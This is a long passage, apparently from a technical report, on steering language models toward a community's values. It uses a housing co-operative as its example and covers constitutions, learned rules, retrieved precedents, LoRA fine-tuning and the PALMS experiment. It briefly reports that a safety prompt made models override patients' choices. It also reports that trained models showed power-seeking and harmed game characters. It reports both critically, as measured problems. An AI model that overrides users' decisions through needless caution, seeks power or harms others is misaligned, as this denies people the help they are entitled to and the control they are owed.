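No constitution was best for every model. The WHO's guidance gave eight of the ten models their highest overall score, but it lowered the score of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, from 1.57 to 1.25. The doctors' principles raised that model's score to 1.67. The safety prompt was mainly meant to prevent harm, but it raised the score for avoiding harm in only five models and lowered the score for respecting patients' choices in eight. A co-operative that adds "always be cautious" to its prompt may likewise get an assistant that makes decisions that members would rather make themselves.

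Yang and colleagues propose rejecting any constitution that lowers a model's score on any of the four principles by more than 0.1 compared with no constitution. From the rest, they choose the one that scores highest on the principle that matters most to the user. If every constitution fails, the model runs without one. The co-operative could apply the same test to noise, privacy and arrears, and reject a new wording that raises the total score but lowers the privacy score too much. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

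### Describing the community instead of writing rules

A community could also tell the model who its members are and leave it to infer what they would want. Most of the tests in *CommunityBench*, by Lin and Wei, worked this way. For each Reddit community in the benchmark's 12,149 items, GPT-4o summarised the members' shared values and outlook from the 50 most upvoted posts. It also described how people talked in the discussion in question. The models read this profile before choosing a reply, and even with it, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 40 percent.

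Larger models did only slightly better. Qwen 2.5 scored 35 percent with 7 billion parameters and 37 percent with 72 billion. The models were much better at telling communities apart. Given a post, some replies and the pattern of votes, GPT-4o picked the right community from a list 84 percent of the time, but it picked the community's preferred reply only 39 percent of the time. It identified communities almost as well without the votes, so it was probably relying on the topic. A model can easily recognise that a question comes from a housing co-operative and still fail to predict its members' views on rent arrears.

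Models did worst when they had only basic information about the community, better with the written profile, and best with the raw history of its conversations. The profile evidently left out information the models could use. Since the models also did worst with small communities, a co-operative of 400 should put whatever it wants the model to know into the prompt.

These results suggest that a paragraph describing a community's members is a poor substitute for stating what they want. They don't show how well a model would follow rules that members had written and voted on, because a machine wrote the profiles.

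### Learning rules from labelled cases

The co-operative may have good verdicts but poor rules, especially if its committee has decided cases for years without writing down why. A model can propose a rule that would explain some of the verdicts. The software then tests the rule on cases and keeps, edits or drops it.

Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, short for Multi-Agent Constitution Learning, automate this process. The system starts with no rules and works through labelled documents in batches of eight:

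1. One copy of the model applies the current rules to the batch.
2. Another looks at the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
3. A third writes the new or revised rule, if there is one.
4. The system tries the new list on the same batch and keeps it only if the score improves. If it doesn't, the system makes a few more attempts and then returns to the old list.

At intervals, the system tests the list on separate documents and saves the best version so far.

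The researchers used this to find private information in legal, financial and medical documents. For each field, they used 160 documents to learn the rules, 16 to choose between versions and 16 for the final test. The system learned nine rules on average, few enough for members to read and debate. One rule was to mark specific dates connected with personal events, such as births, but not vague phrases such as "on a day in June".

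With Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from 2024, the learned rules scored 67 out of 100 on legal documents. The score, F1, combines the share of marked phrases that were correct with the share of correct phrases that the model found. Two other automatic methods of improving prompts scored 50 and 44. With a smaller model of 3 billion parameters, the rules scored 36, compared with 57 for fine-tuning on the same documents. A version of the system that also fine-tuned the copies of the model that write and apply the rules scored 59.

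A document can contain many private phrases, so 160 documents hold more labels than 160 verdicts do. People also usually disagree less about whether a date is private than about how to treat a neighbour. The figures therefore don't show that 160 cases are enough to learn a community's values, but the procedure suits a file the size of the co-operative's. The co-operative could use 160 of its 200 steering cases for learning and the other 40 to choose between versions.

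Suppose the unsteered model gets three arrears cases in a batch wrong because it threatens formal notice too early. The system proposes the rule "always offer a payment plan first". This corrects all three but makes the model get a fourth case wrong, in which the member had already broken two payment plans, so the system adds an exception. In a batch of eight, each case is worth 12.5 percentage points, so a rule that happens to fit one odd case can look like a large improvement. The committee may notice this when it checks the rules against the 40 separate cases.

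*ProMoral-Bench* makes small edits to moral situations and checks whether a model keeps or reverses its judgement. A test like this could help to find where a learned rule stops working. The co-operative could change one fact in a decided case, such as whether the complainant agreed to be named, and ask members whether the verdict should change too.

Inverse Constitutional AI starts from preference pairs and looks for principles that would explain the choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) builds on this method and, like it, breaks ties at random when annotators have no majority. That is risky for a small community, because with only a few hundred cases, a few randomly broken ties could produce a rule. It would be safer to leave tied cases out and tell members that opinion is divided.

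A rule can also fit the verdicts perfectly yet be one nobody would defend. If the committee has tended to side with long-standing members, the system may learn "give more weight to the person who has lived here longer". *Beyond Preferences* judges principles by standards that could help here, including fairness, clarity and whether someone could twist the principle for malicious purposes. The co-operative should put learned rules to a vote like any others, which may also show members biases in their committee's past verdicts.

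### What rules achieve without examples

The co-operative can expect its rules, without any examples, to move many answers in the intended direction, mostly where the model's defaults differ from what members want. The gain should be most reliable for rules about visible actions, such as withholding a name or mentioning a payment plan first, because they leave little to interpret. Neither Balaji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared answers with a community's own verdicts, so the co-operative still needs its held-out cases to measure how far the rules would raise adherence above the unsteered model's 62 percent.

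Some values are hard to put into rules. Members may agree that privacy and openness matter but be unable to say in advance how much risk to a child would justify breaking a promise of confidentiality. They may recognise a condescending reply but struggle to define condescension. The committee can add exceptions, but Thareja and colleagues warn that a new rule may conflict with existing ones or make previously correct answers wrong. They also warn that longer lists are harder for people to check.

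Their own results show how much a list of rules can leave out. The medical documents contained 49 kinds of private information, and in one set of runs the 14B model scored only 16 with the learned rules alone. When the researchers added the five most similar training documents to the prompt, with their correct labels, the score rose to 50. On the legal documents, where private phrases were sparser, the same addition raised the score from 72 to 80. These scores are rough because each field had only 16 test documents. The medical rules alone had scored 27 in the main comparison, but the score with the added examples was still nearly double that.

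## Examples in the prompt, fixed or retrieved

The five labelled documents that Thareja and colleagues added to each prompt improved the model's answers without changing its weights. The model inferred from the labels how to treat the next document, an ability researchers call in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, and illustrates it with a list of English words, each followed by its French translation. If the list ends with "cheese", the model should add "fromage", even without an instruction to translate.

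A community can use its verdicts in the same way. It can put a fixed set of cases in every prompt, or have software retrieve different cases for each question.

### How a model learns from examples it only reads

Pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns in text. If a prompt contains eight disputes about rent and each ends with the offer of a payment plan, a ninth will probably end the same way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this process with a formula. They treat the model's default as a starting belief and each example as evidence that can change it:

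log odds of the wanted answer = b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds of the wanted answer without any, so b is negative when the model's default goes against the community. γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each extra example count for less than the one before. Suppose b is −3, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The probability of the wanted answer is 5 percent with no examples, 27 percent with 4, 50 percent with 9, 73 percent with 16 and 95 percent with 36.

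Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They showed it up to 128 statements, each with a yes or no answer that matched a trait such as narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning, and asked whether it would make a further statement. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer that matched the trait rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. With an extra term for steering vectors, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results it had not been fitted to. The rise was steeper or levelled off sooner for some traits the model already tended to show.

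The co-operative may therefore need two examples for a value that the model's answers already nearly reflect, and dozens for one that the developer trained the model to avoid. Three examples that have no visible effect may still have brought the model closer to the point where its answers change.

All the examples in these experiments pointed the same way, which is unlikely in a real file of verdicts. In the theory behind the formula, an example with the opposite verdict counts as evidence against the others, so fifteen lenient cases and five strict ones would have no more effect than ten lenient ones.

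A model can also seem to have learned from examples when it is only following its default. *SCENE* (2026), a benchmark that places a model in a group chat with an unstated norm, controls for this by using pairs of opposite norms. In one group, members acknowledge a useful post with only a reaction, while another group finds that dismissive and expects a written reply. The co-operative can run a similar check by reversing the verdicts in its examples. If the model's answers stay the same, the examples were not affecting them.

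### Choosing and ordering a fixed set

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of examples can matter. The researchers asked models to find rule-breaking posts on the social network Bluesky. Their main test used 1,000 random posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7 percent unsafe. The models included Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4, all from 2026. Each prompt contained ten past posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts. The researchers chose the violations either at random, by taking the most typical posts of each type, or by taking those most similar to the post under review.

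Most models did best with typical examples. They did much worse with the examples most similar to the post being judged, because they flagged too many posts, particularly as rude. The mix of examples may partly explain this. Bluesky's moderators mainly use nine labels, so violations outnumbered safe posts by about nine to one. The safe posts also came from organisations such as news outlets and universities. A harmless joke would therefore appear in the prompt alongside jokes that moderators had acted against, with no acceptable jokes for comparison.

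If all the arrears cases in the prompt end in leniency, the model can't learn from them when not to be lenient. The co-operative can avoid this by including near misses, which are similar cases that members decided differently. For example, it could pair a case in which members withheld a complainant's name with one in which they gave it because the complainant had agreed.

The order of the examples in a prompt can also affect the model's answers. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, cites earlier work on this effect. A committee can check for it by asking the same questions several times with the examples shuffled. If a verdict changes with the order, the examples aren't enough to settle that question, and it may need a written rule.

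### From three examples to several hundred

The first few examples can help noticeably, but a good instruction may help much more. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tested prompts meant to bring out a trait, with and without three pairs of example answers. In each pair, one answer showed the trait and the other did not. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 4 for trait expression, instruction following and fluency. The table gives the combined scores, averaged over three subject areas and three levels of detail.

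| Model | No steering | Prompt without examples | Prompt with three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 3.10 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 | 2.90 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 2.90 | 3.35 |

The researchers also varied the number of examples from 0 to 16. For broad traits, such as expressing autonomy, a few examples often gave most of the gain. For narrow requirements, such as using the word "self-authored", extra examples usually helped less and sometimes made the replies worse. The researchers suspect that the model picks up accidental features of the examples' wording. If all the co-operative's sample answers about arrears begin by thanking the member for getting in touch, the model may copy the thanks more reliably than the committee's decision to offer a payment plan.

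Most research on larger numbers of examples concerns tasks, not values. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance rose with the first examples, peaked and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples even in the larger models. Bigelow and colleagues used 128 statements, apparently the most anyone has tested on traits resembling values, and there the effect levelled off. Majumdar and colleagues came closer to testing a community's verdicts on current models, with about 100 posts in each prompt, but they did not vary the number. Nobody appears to have published a test that gives a 2026 long-context model several hundred verdicts from one community and measures whether the later ones help.

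The co-operative could run such a test itself. At about 150 tokens each, its 200 steering cases come to 30,000 tokens, which many current models can read in one prompt. It could set aside 40 cases to check the answers and try prompts with 5, 20, 80 and 160 of the others. At 100 questions a week, including all 200 cases in each prompt would add 3 million tokens a week, while including five would add 75,000.

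### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval keeps prompts short by choosing a few cases for each question:

1. An embedding model converts the description of each past case into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The software does this once and stores the results.
2. When a member asks a question, the same embedding model converts it into a vector.
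3. The software compares the question with every stored case using cosine similarity, which is q·c / (|q||c|) for a question vector q and a case vector c. A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have no direction in common.
4. The software adds the highest-scoring cases, with their verdicts, to the prompt.
5. The model reads the rules, the cases and the question, and answers.

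Suppose a member asks, "Is the woman next door behind with her rent?" To keep the arithmetic simple, the vectors below have only three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns money, privacy and noise. The question's vector is (8, 4, 0).

| Past case | Verdict | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member two months in arrears asks what happens next | Offer a payment plan | (9, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
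| A member asks whether the last tenant of her flat left owing rent | Decline to say | (6, 7, 0) | 0.92 |
| A member asks to pay her rent a week late | Agree once | (7, 0, 0) | 0.89 |
| A member asks who complained about noise from her flat | Withhold the name, offer mediation | (0, 7, 7) | 0.32 |

The closest match is on the right topic but has the wrong verdict, because the member is asking about someone else's arrears. If the software adds only that case, the model may discuss the neighbour's payment plan. If it adds two or three, the prompt will also include the case in which members declined to answer. The numbers in real vectors don't have simple meanings like these, so members can see which case came first but can't easily tell why.

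A question may also need rewriting before the search. *A Survey of Personalization* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for ambiguous questions, especially in conversations. If a member has been discussing rent and then asks "What about hers?", the software has almost nothing to match from that question alone. Software can also search for shared words instead of shared meaning, which may work better if members refer to a policy by its number.

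### Precedents compared with written rules

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, added a step that could prevent the mistake about the neighbour's rent. Their software retrieved the 15 most similar past cases. GPT-4 Turbo then marked each, one at a time, as a precedent or as not applicable, and the precedents' verdicts determined the result. The model could therefore reject the closest match because the person asking was not the person in arrears.

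The researchers compared this with giving the same model written guidelines. In three Reddit communities, the model had to predict whether moderators had kept or removed a comment. For two groups with different experiences of online abuse, it had to predict how toxic they would rate a post on a five-point scale. The model was 21 to 33 percentage points more accurate with precedents than with guidelines in four of the five groups. In the fifth, a forum about personal conflicts, the difference was 11 points and could have been due to chance.

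People who followed the same procedure also did better than people who used the guidelines, by 16 to 23 points in the same four groups. But when people read the cases and then decided freely, they did not do significantly better than with guidelines in those groups. These tests were small, with 10 to 30 comments from each forum. The researchers could not repeat this comparison with the model because the cases did not fit in its context window. The results for people still suggest that a community should try making the model follow the precedents the community accepts, instead of only showing the model similar cases.

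The number of cases retrieved had a less consistent effect. Accuracy levelled off in most groups, but it did so at 3 cases in one group and was still rising at 10 in another. Results with one to three cases were unpredictable, so the single closest case is a poor basis for a decision.

Majumdar and colleagues found no such advantage for examples. They used F1, the same combined score as Thareja and colleagues, but on a scale from 0 to 1. On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59 with typical examples and 0.60 with the written policy, GPT-5.6 scored 0.42 and 0.41, and Gemma 4 scored 0.47 and 0.52. Only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so the small differences mean little. With examples, GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 found more of the unsafe posts, but a smaller share of the posts they flagged was unsafe. Examples also cost 2.7 times as much as the policy for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much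 for GPT-5.6, partly because many posts contained images.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. The Bluesky policy given to the models had about 3,000 words and included detailed exceptions, which leaves less for examples to add. In the Reddit tests, the precedents and the correct answers both came from moderators' actual decisions, whereas in the Bluesky test, the examples came from the network's moderation service and the correct answers from the researchers. The researchers disagreed with the service on about one in six of the posts it had labelled, judging them safe.

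The co-operative more closely resembles the Reddit communities because it has two pages of rules and its own file of verdicts. That changes if an old committee decided the cases in the file and panels of current members judge the held-out cases. Retrieval would then reproduce the old committee's habits, and the adherence rate would fall.

### Choosing cases by the group's norms

A similar case isn't always useful, since members may have disagreed about it or hardly cared. *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore ranks cases partly by how the group felt about them. It stores individual members' ratings of several possible responses to each situation and calculates two measures from them. Stability is the negative of the variance between members' ratings of a response, averaged over the responses, so it is high when members agree about each response. Contrast is the variance between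 one member's ratings of the different responses, averaged over the members, so it is high when members care which response the model gives.

In the next table, three members of the co-operative have rated two replies from 1 to 5 in each of three cases.

| Case | Ratings for withholding the name | Ratings for giving it | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained about the noise? | 5, 5, 4 | 1, 1, 2 | −0.22 | 3.00 |
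| Who reported the dog that bit a child? | 5, 1, 5 | 1, 5, 1 | −3.56 | 4.00 |
| Who booked the laundry room? | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 4, 3 | −0.11 | 0.08 |

The noise case is the best example of a shared norm. Members feel strongly about the dog but disagree, and they barely mind who knows about the laundry. The software ranks cases by a weighted sum of stability, contrast and text similarity. It learns the weights for each group from additional rated situations, choosing the weights that best predict how closely the ratings of an old case will match those of a new one.

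Chen and colleagues tested this with four groups of Americans, divided by party and whether they regularly took part in religious activities. The store had 360 situations, taken from people's conversations with chatbots about values and controversial subjects. The researchers used another 150 to learn the weights and compare prompts, and 75 for the final test. In all, 544 people rated responses for the first two sets. The best prompt for GPT-4o showed the group's favourite and least favourite responses to each retrieved situation.

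A separate set of 120 people rated the final answers on a five-point scale. The table shows how much higher or lower each group rated GPT-4o's steered answers than its unsteered ones.

| Group | Text similarity only | With the group's norms |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

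Retrieval by similarity alone made the answers slightly worse for both Republican groups, even though the examples came from their own ratings. Using the groups' norms made the results more even, but the gains were tiny. Across all four groups, no method was significantly better than the others, and Llama 3 8B hardly improved. The measures of agreement were also rough, because the design guaranteed only two raters from each group for each situation.

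When the researchers treated all four groups as one, text similarity worked about as well as the more complicated method. A co-operative whose members broadly agree can therefore start with text similarity. If it has recorded how members voted, it can also leave badly split cases out of the store without learning any weights.

### Scored examples

Examples can also show a model how to measure a value. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way in a method called few-shot comparative regression. A community first sets a target for each of its values on a scale from 0 to 1. For a new question with several possible replies, the software retrieves five similar situations whose replies already have scores, chosen so that together they cover every level of the scale. The model uses these examples to score the new replies, one value at a time. The software then picks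 the reply whose scores are closest to the targets.

Suppose the co-operative's targets are 1.0 for privacy, 0.8 for leniency and 0.3 for openness. The model scores one draft at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and another at 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Their straight-line distances from the target are 0.17 and 0.85, so the software picks the first draft. Members can read the scores and the model's reason for each.

The researchers tested the method on moral questions from an online forum, using scores for six values such as care, loyalty and authority. They also tested it on general requests, using scores for qualities such as helpfulness and length. Guessing would be right about half the time. With the method, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, picked the reply closest to the target for 58.9 percent of the moral questions and 68.4 percent of the general requests. When the prompt only described the target, the figures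 were 54.8 and 57.2 percent.

Most of this improvement came from scoring the replies, and little came from the examples. In tests on two smaller models, scored examples added between 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points. Adding five similar situations to an ordinary prompt, with the correct reply marked in each, changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +0.3 points. Unlike a mark on the correct reply, a score can show what strong protection of privacy looks like.

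To use the method, the co-operative's members would still have to score replies on every value and agree on the targets, including how much openness to give up for privacy. Once the model has scored a set of replies, though, they can change the targets without running the model again.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

Ranking by similarity always produces a closest case, even when none is relevant. A question about a doorbell camera may bring up five cases about noise at front doors, and the model may treat them as guidance. Chen and Zhang found that when their software retrieved only a few cases, none of them had the right verdict for some questions. Projects on national cultures can fill such gaps from large surveys, as *ValuesRAG* does with the World Values Survey, but a co-operative has only its own file of cases. The co-operative can set a minimum similarity and, when no case reaches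 it, have the model use the rules alone or refer the member to the committee.

The co-operative can look for similar cases with opposite verdicts before using a language model. For each of its 200 steering cases, the software finds the most similar of the other 199 and compares the two verdicts. If 30 pairs conflict, members can read them and find out why. Often one fact will explain the difference, and the committee should state it clearly in both descriptions.

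Other pairs will conflict because the committee changed its mind. If it gave members in arrears one month to pay in 2019 but three months to pay in 2025, both cases may appear in the same prompt. Going with the majority verdict doesn't help when four of the five closest cases predate the change. The co-operative should date each case and remove those that members have overruled. Some contradictions will remain because two values really conflict, and *PICACO* reports that models struggle to reconcile several such values in one prompt. Members have to settle these conflicts themselves.

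The store can also reveal members' secrets. A file of disputes contains names, debts, illnesses and complaints, and retrieval copies parts of it into prompts for other members' questions. Instructing the model to keep these details confidential lowers the risk, but it may still repeat them because they are in its prompt. Any company that runs the embedding model or the language model also receives the details. Li and colleagues mention one retrieval system designed to generate text privately on a user's own device. This would avoid sending the file elsewhere, but the model could still reveal one member's details to another.

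It is safer to rewrite each case before storing it. Removing names may not be enough in a community of 400, where "a nurse on the third floor who fell behind after her divorce" identifies one person. Rewriting this as "a member two months in arrears after a drop in income" keeps the facts the verdict depended on. If an identifying detail still gets through, the co-operative can delete the case so that later prompts don't include it, whereas a model trained on the case would keep whatever it had learned.

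## Fine-tuning on tens to thousands of examples

Fine-tuning stores the effect of a community's examples in the model's weights, so the assistant no longer has to read them before every answer. To fine-tune a model, the co-operative would need demonstrations of replies to members. Its steering cases record only verdicts, and a model trained on these alone would learn to produce verdicts instead of replies.

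### How the weights change

In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a question and then works through the sample answer token by token. At each token, the software checks how much probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. The loss measures how badly it did:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the question, y_t is token number t of the answer, and T is the number of tokens. Suppose a sample answer contains "We can offer you a payment plan", and the model gave "payment" a probability of 0.05. That token adds 3.0 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds only 0.5. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Every token counts equally, so training rewards copying a greeting as much as copying a decision.

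Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which takes a lot of memory. The method in *LoRA* (2021) leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

A typical matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. The rank r sets the width of the add-on, so if r is 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. A reduces the layer's 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B turns those into 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies these by α/r and adds them to the layer's usual output, so an α of 32 with a rank of 16 doubles the addition. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable weights as r(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the matrix's input and output sizes. Here that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8 percent of the number in the original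 matrix.

On the largest GPT-3 model, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. In the original tests, it performed as well as full fine-tuning or better. Hugging Face's developer guide *LoRA Without Regret* cites later research in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67 percent of the computation.

The co-operative can remove the whole add-on at any time and get the original model back, but it has to train again to remove the effect of a single case.

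### Why a small add-on can still overfit

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new cases. This can happen even with add-ons of 0.8 percent, because developers usually attach them to many matrices. In a model with 32 layers, add-ons to four matrices in each layer have 16.8 million trainable weights in total. The co-operative's 200 sample answers, at 260 tokens each, contain 52,000 tokens, so there are over 300 trainable weights for every token, enough to memorise the answers. The model could then repeat the sample reply to one member in arrears word for word but still threaten another with formal notice.

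The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, affects this risk. A rate that is too low hardly changes the model, while one that is too high can make it lose abilities it already had. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests rates between 0.0001 and 0.0003 for LoRA and a starting rank of 16. For small datasets it also suggests 5 percent dropout, which randomly switches off part of the add-on's input during training so that the model doesn't rely too much on any one detail. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that the best rate generally falls as the rank rises, so a developer who changes the rank has to search for the rate again.

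An epoch is one pass through the training examples. If the co-operative trains on 160 demonstrations in batches of four, it updates the model 40 times per epoch. With more epochs, the model can learn the pattern better, but it is also more likely to memorise the wording. In *Aplaud* (2026), which adapted models to individual users with limited data, going from 5 to 10 epochs lowered accuracy from 78.6 to 76.9 percent on one dataset and from 65.4 to 64.3 percent on another.

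Early stopping means saving a copy of the model after each epoch and keeping the one that does best on examples outside the training set. The co-operative could use the other 40 of its 200 steering cases for this. The results might look like this:

| Epochs | Loss on the training answers | Matches on the 40 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 31 |
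| 10 | 0.1 | 27 |

The training loss keeps falling, but the model does best on new cases after three epochs. A difference of one match between three and five epochs could easily be chance. The co-operative shouldn't use its 100 held-out cases to choose which copy to keep, because picking the one that happens to do best on them would make the adherence rate look too high.

The training method can matter as much as the number of examples. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with a version that changes the add-on's coordinates after three epochs. The table shows how often each correctly judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Guessing would be right about half the time.

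| Labelled examples | Ordinary LoRA | Modified LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54% | 57% |
| 32 | 53% | 61% |
| 64 | 64% | 79% |
| 128 | 78% | 83% |
| 256 | 85% | 84% |

With 64 examples, the modified version did about as well as ordinary LoRA did with 128, but with 256 it no longer had an advantage. A third version, trained at the same learning rate as the others, learned so badly that it gave the same answer to every input on most tasks with 128 or more examples. Film reviews are also simpler than disputes between neighbours, so a co-operative shouldn't expect 85 percent adherence from 256 verdicts.

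### PALMS and its eighty texts

An early experiment changed a model's answers to questions of value with far fewer examples than most fine-tuning used. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) ran it at OpenAI on GPT-3, a family of models that had only been pretrained, and described it in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight sensitive categories, such as health, relationships and political opinion, and wrote a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. The positions drew largely on human rights law and Western movements for equality, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021).

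A professional writer then answered 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered categories where the model had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the model's output was no better than her samples. The researchers noticed that it also tended to be more biased.

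The researchers fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, for two epochs. They trained the largest model on four texts at a time, so they updated its weights only about 40 times, at a learning rate of 0.000002. As a control, they trained other copies on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia.

For the final test, each model answered 40 new questions three times. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the researchers' position, without knowing which model wrote it. The models trained on the 80 texts scored significantly higher than the unsteered ones in every category, and larger models gained more. The average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.58 on political questions and from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. On an automatic measure of toxic language, the control models scored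 between the unsteered models and those trained on the 80 texts. Accuracy on most tests of general ability stayed within 1 percent of the original.

Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the models applied the positions to new topics. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the training brought out attitudes already present in GPT-3's pretraining data. If so, the method may work less well for communities that rarely appear in that data.

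After training, the models used derogatory words less often when describing social groups, but the training also introduced some new biases. "Tomboy" appeared among the top words for women, and the largest model linked Jewish people with intelligence. Some of the smaller models still linked Muslims with terrorism.

The control doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the values. Its passages were not questions and answers, so the models trained on them saw no examples of answering a question calmly. The unsteered GPT-3 needed such examples. In one test, it answered a question about sexual consent by insulting the person who asked. A current assistant already answers politely, so a community that repeated the experiment would start from a much better model and might see a smaller gain.

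In small trials with the largest model, the PALMS researchers gradually increased the number of examples and checked the model's punctuation, whether it answered the question, and whether its answers were the right length. These mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. The researchers planned for 70 to be safe, and later added ten more on weak categories. People sometimes conclude that about 60 examples are enough to teach a model values, but PALMS did not report how raters' scores changed with the number of examples.

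"Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets" predicted that larger models would need fewer examples, because the same 80 texts affected them more. It also raised the question of whether putting the texts in the prompt would work as well as training on them, but they did not all fit in GPT-3's prompt. They would fit in the prompts of many current models, since the dataset was only about 120 kilobytes.

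*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 examples for a broader purpose, turning a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters into a general assistant. Of these, 750 came mostly from online forums and how-to guides, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. People judged the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of comparisons. In tests on a smaller model, varied questions and better answers helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did not. The researchers concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a format and style. Loss on new text did not track the quality of the answers, so they chose when to stop training by reading answers to 50 separate questions. A committee should judge its candidate models the same way.

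### Training on survey answers

Members can rate a statement much faster than they can write a 200-word reply. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings alone could change how a model judges real situations. They prepared 594 statements covering 20 values, such as the belief that honest communication builds trust. They combined these with differently worded instructions to make 16,000 training examples, each answered with a single number from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (important). At ten seconds a statement, a member could rate all 594 in under two hours.

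The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B). In each run, they gave every statement about one value a low rating and kept the model's own ratings for the other 19 values. They compared the result with a copy of the model trained on its own unchanged ratings, so any difference had to come from the new ratings, not the training format.

On statements outside the training set, the target value fell by about two points in each model, while the other values moved by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The second test used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to personal security should judge the refusal more harshly.

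| Model | Fall in the target value's rating | Shift in judgements of dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2.24 | 11.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.03 | 2.9 points |
| Falcon3 7B | 1.87 | 0.9 points |

The shift is even smaller than it looks, because the measure counts probability that moves between judgements twice, once as a fall and once as a rise. Moving 5 percentage points from one judgement to another therefore counts as 10.

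The averages also hide large differences between values. Training the models to rate personal security lower moved Qwen's judgements 34 points in the expected direction but Falcon's 6 points in the wrong one, even though Falcon's ratings had fallen as intended. Judgements involving politeness and consideration for others moved the wrong way in two of the models. Nie and colleagues think the training statements, which mentioned saying "please" and smiling at strangers, were too narrow for dilemmas about difficult relationships.

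In text adventure games, the researchers changed several values at once. Training Qwen to put less weight on power and more on other people cut its power-seeking by 20 percent and its harm to other characters by 47 percent. Llama and Falcon did not improve in the same way, perhaps because their power-seeking was lower to begin with.

A model can therefore learn to say that privacy matters without protecting anyone's privacy. If the co-operative trains on ratings, it should include statements close to its real disputes, such as "I would keep a complainant's name secret even if the neighbour were a friend", and test the trained model on cases. The experiment also didn't compare any model with the verdicts of an actual community, because GPT-4o decided which way each judgement should move.

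### Why a voice needs more data than a position

In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model for each of six Twitter communities that discussed diet and body image, so that it would sound like a member. Each model was trained on at most 10,000 of its community's own tweets, and the smallest community had only 2,900. Each was also trained on 52,000 other demonstrations from Alpaca, the collection of everyday tasks that Bhatia and colleagues also used, which kept it able to follow ordinary instructions.

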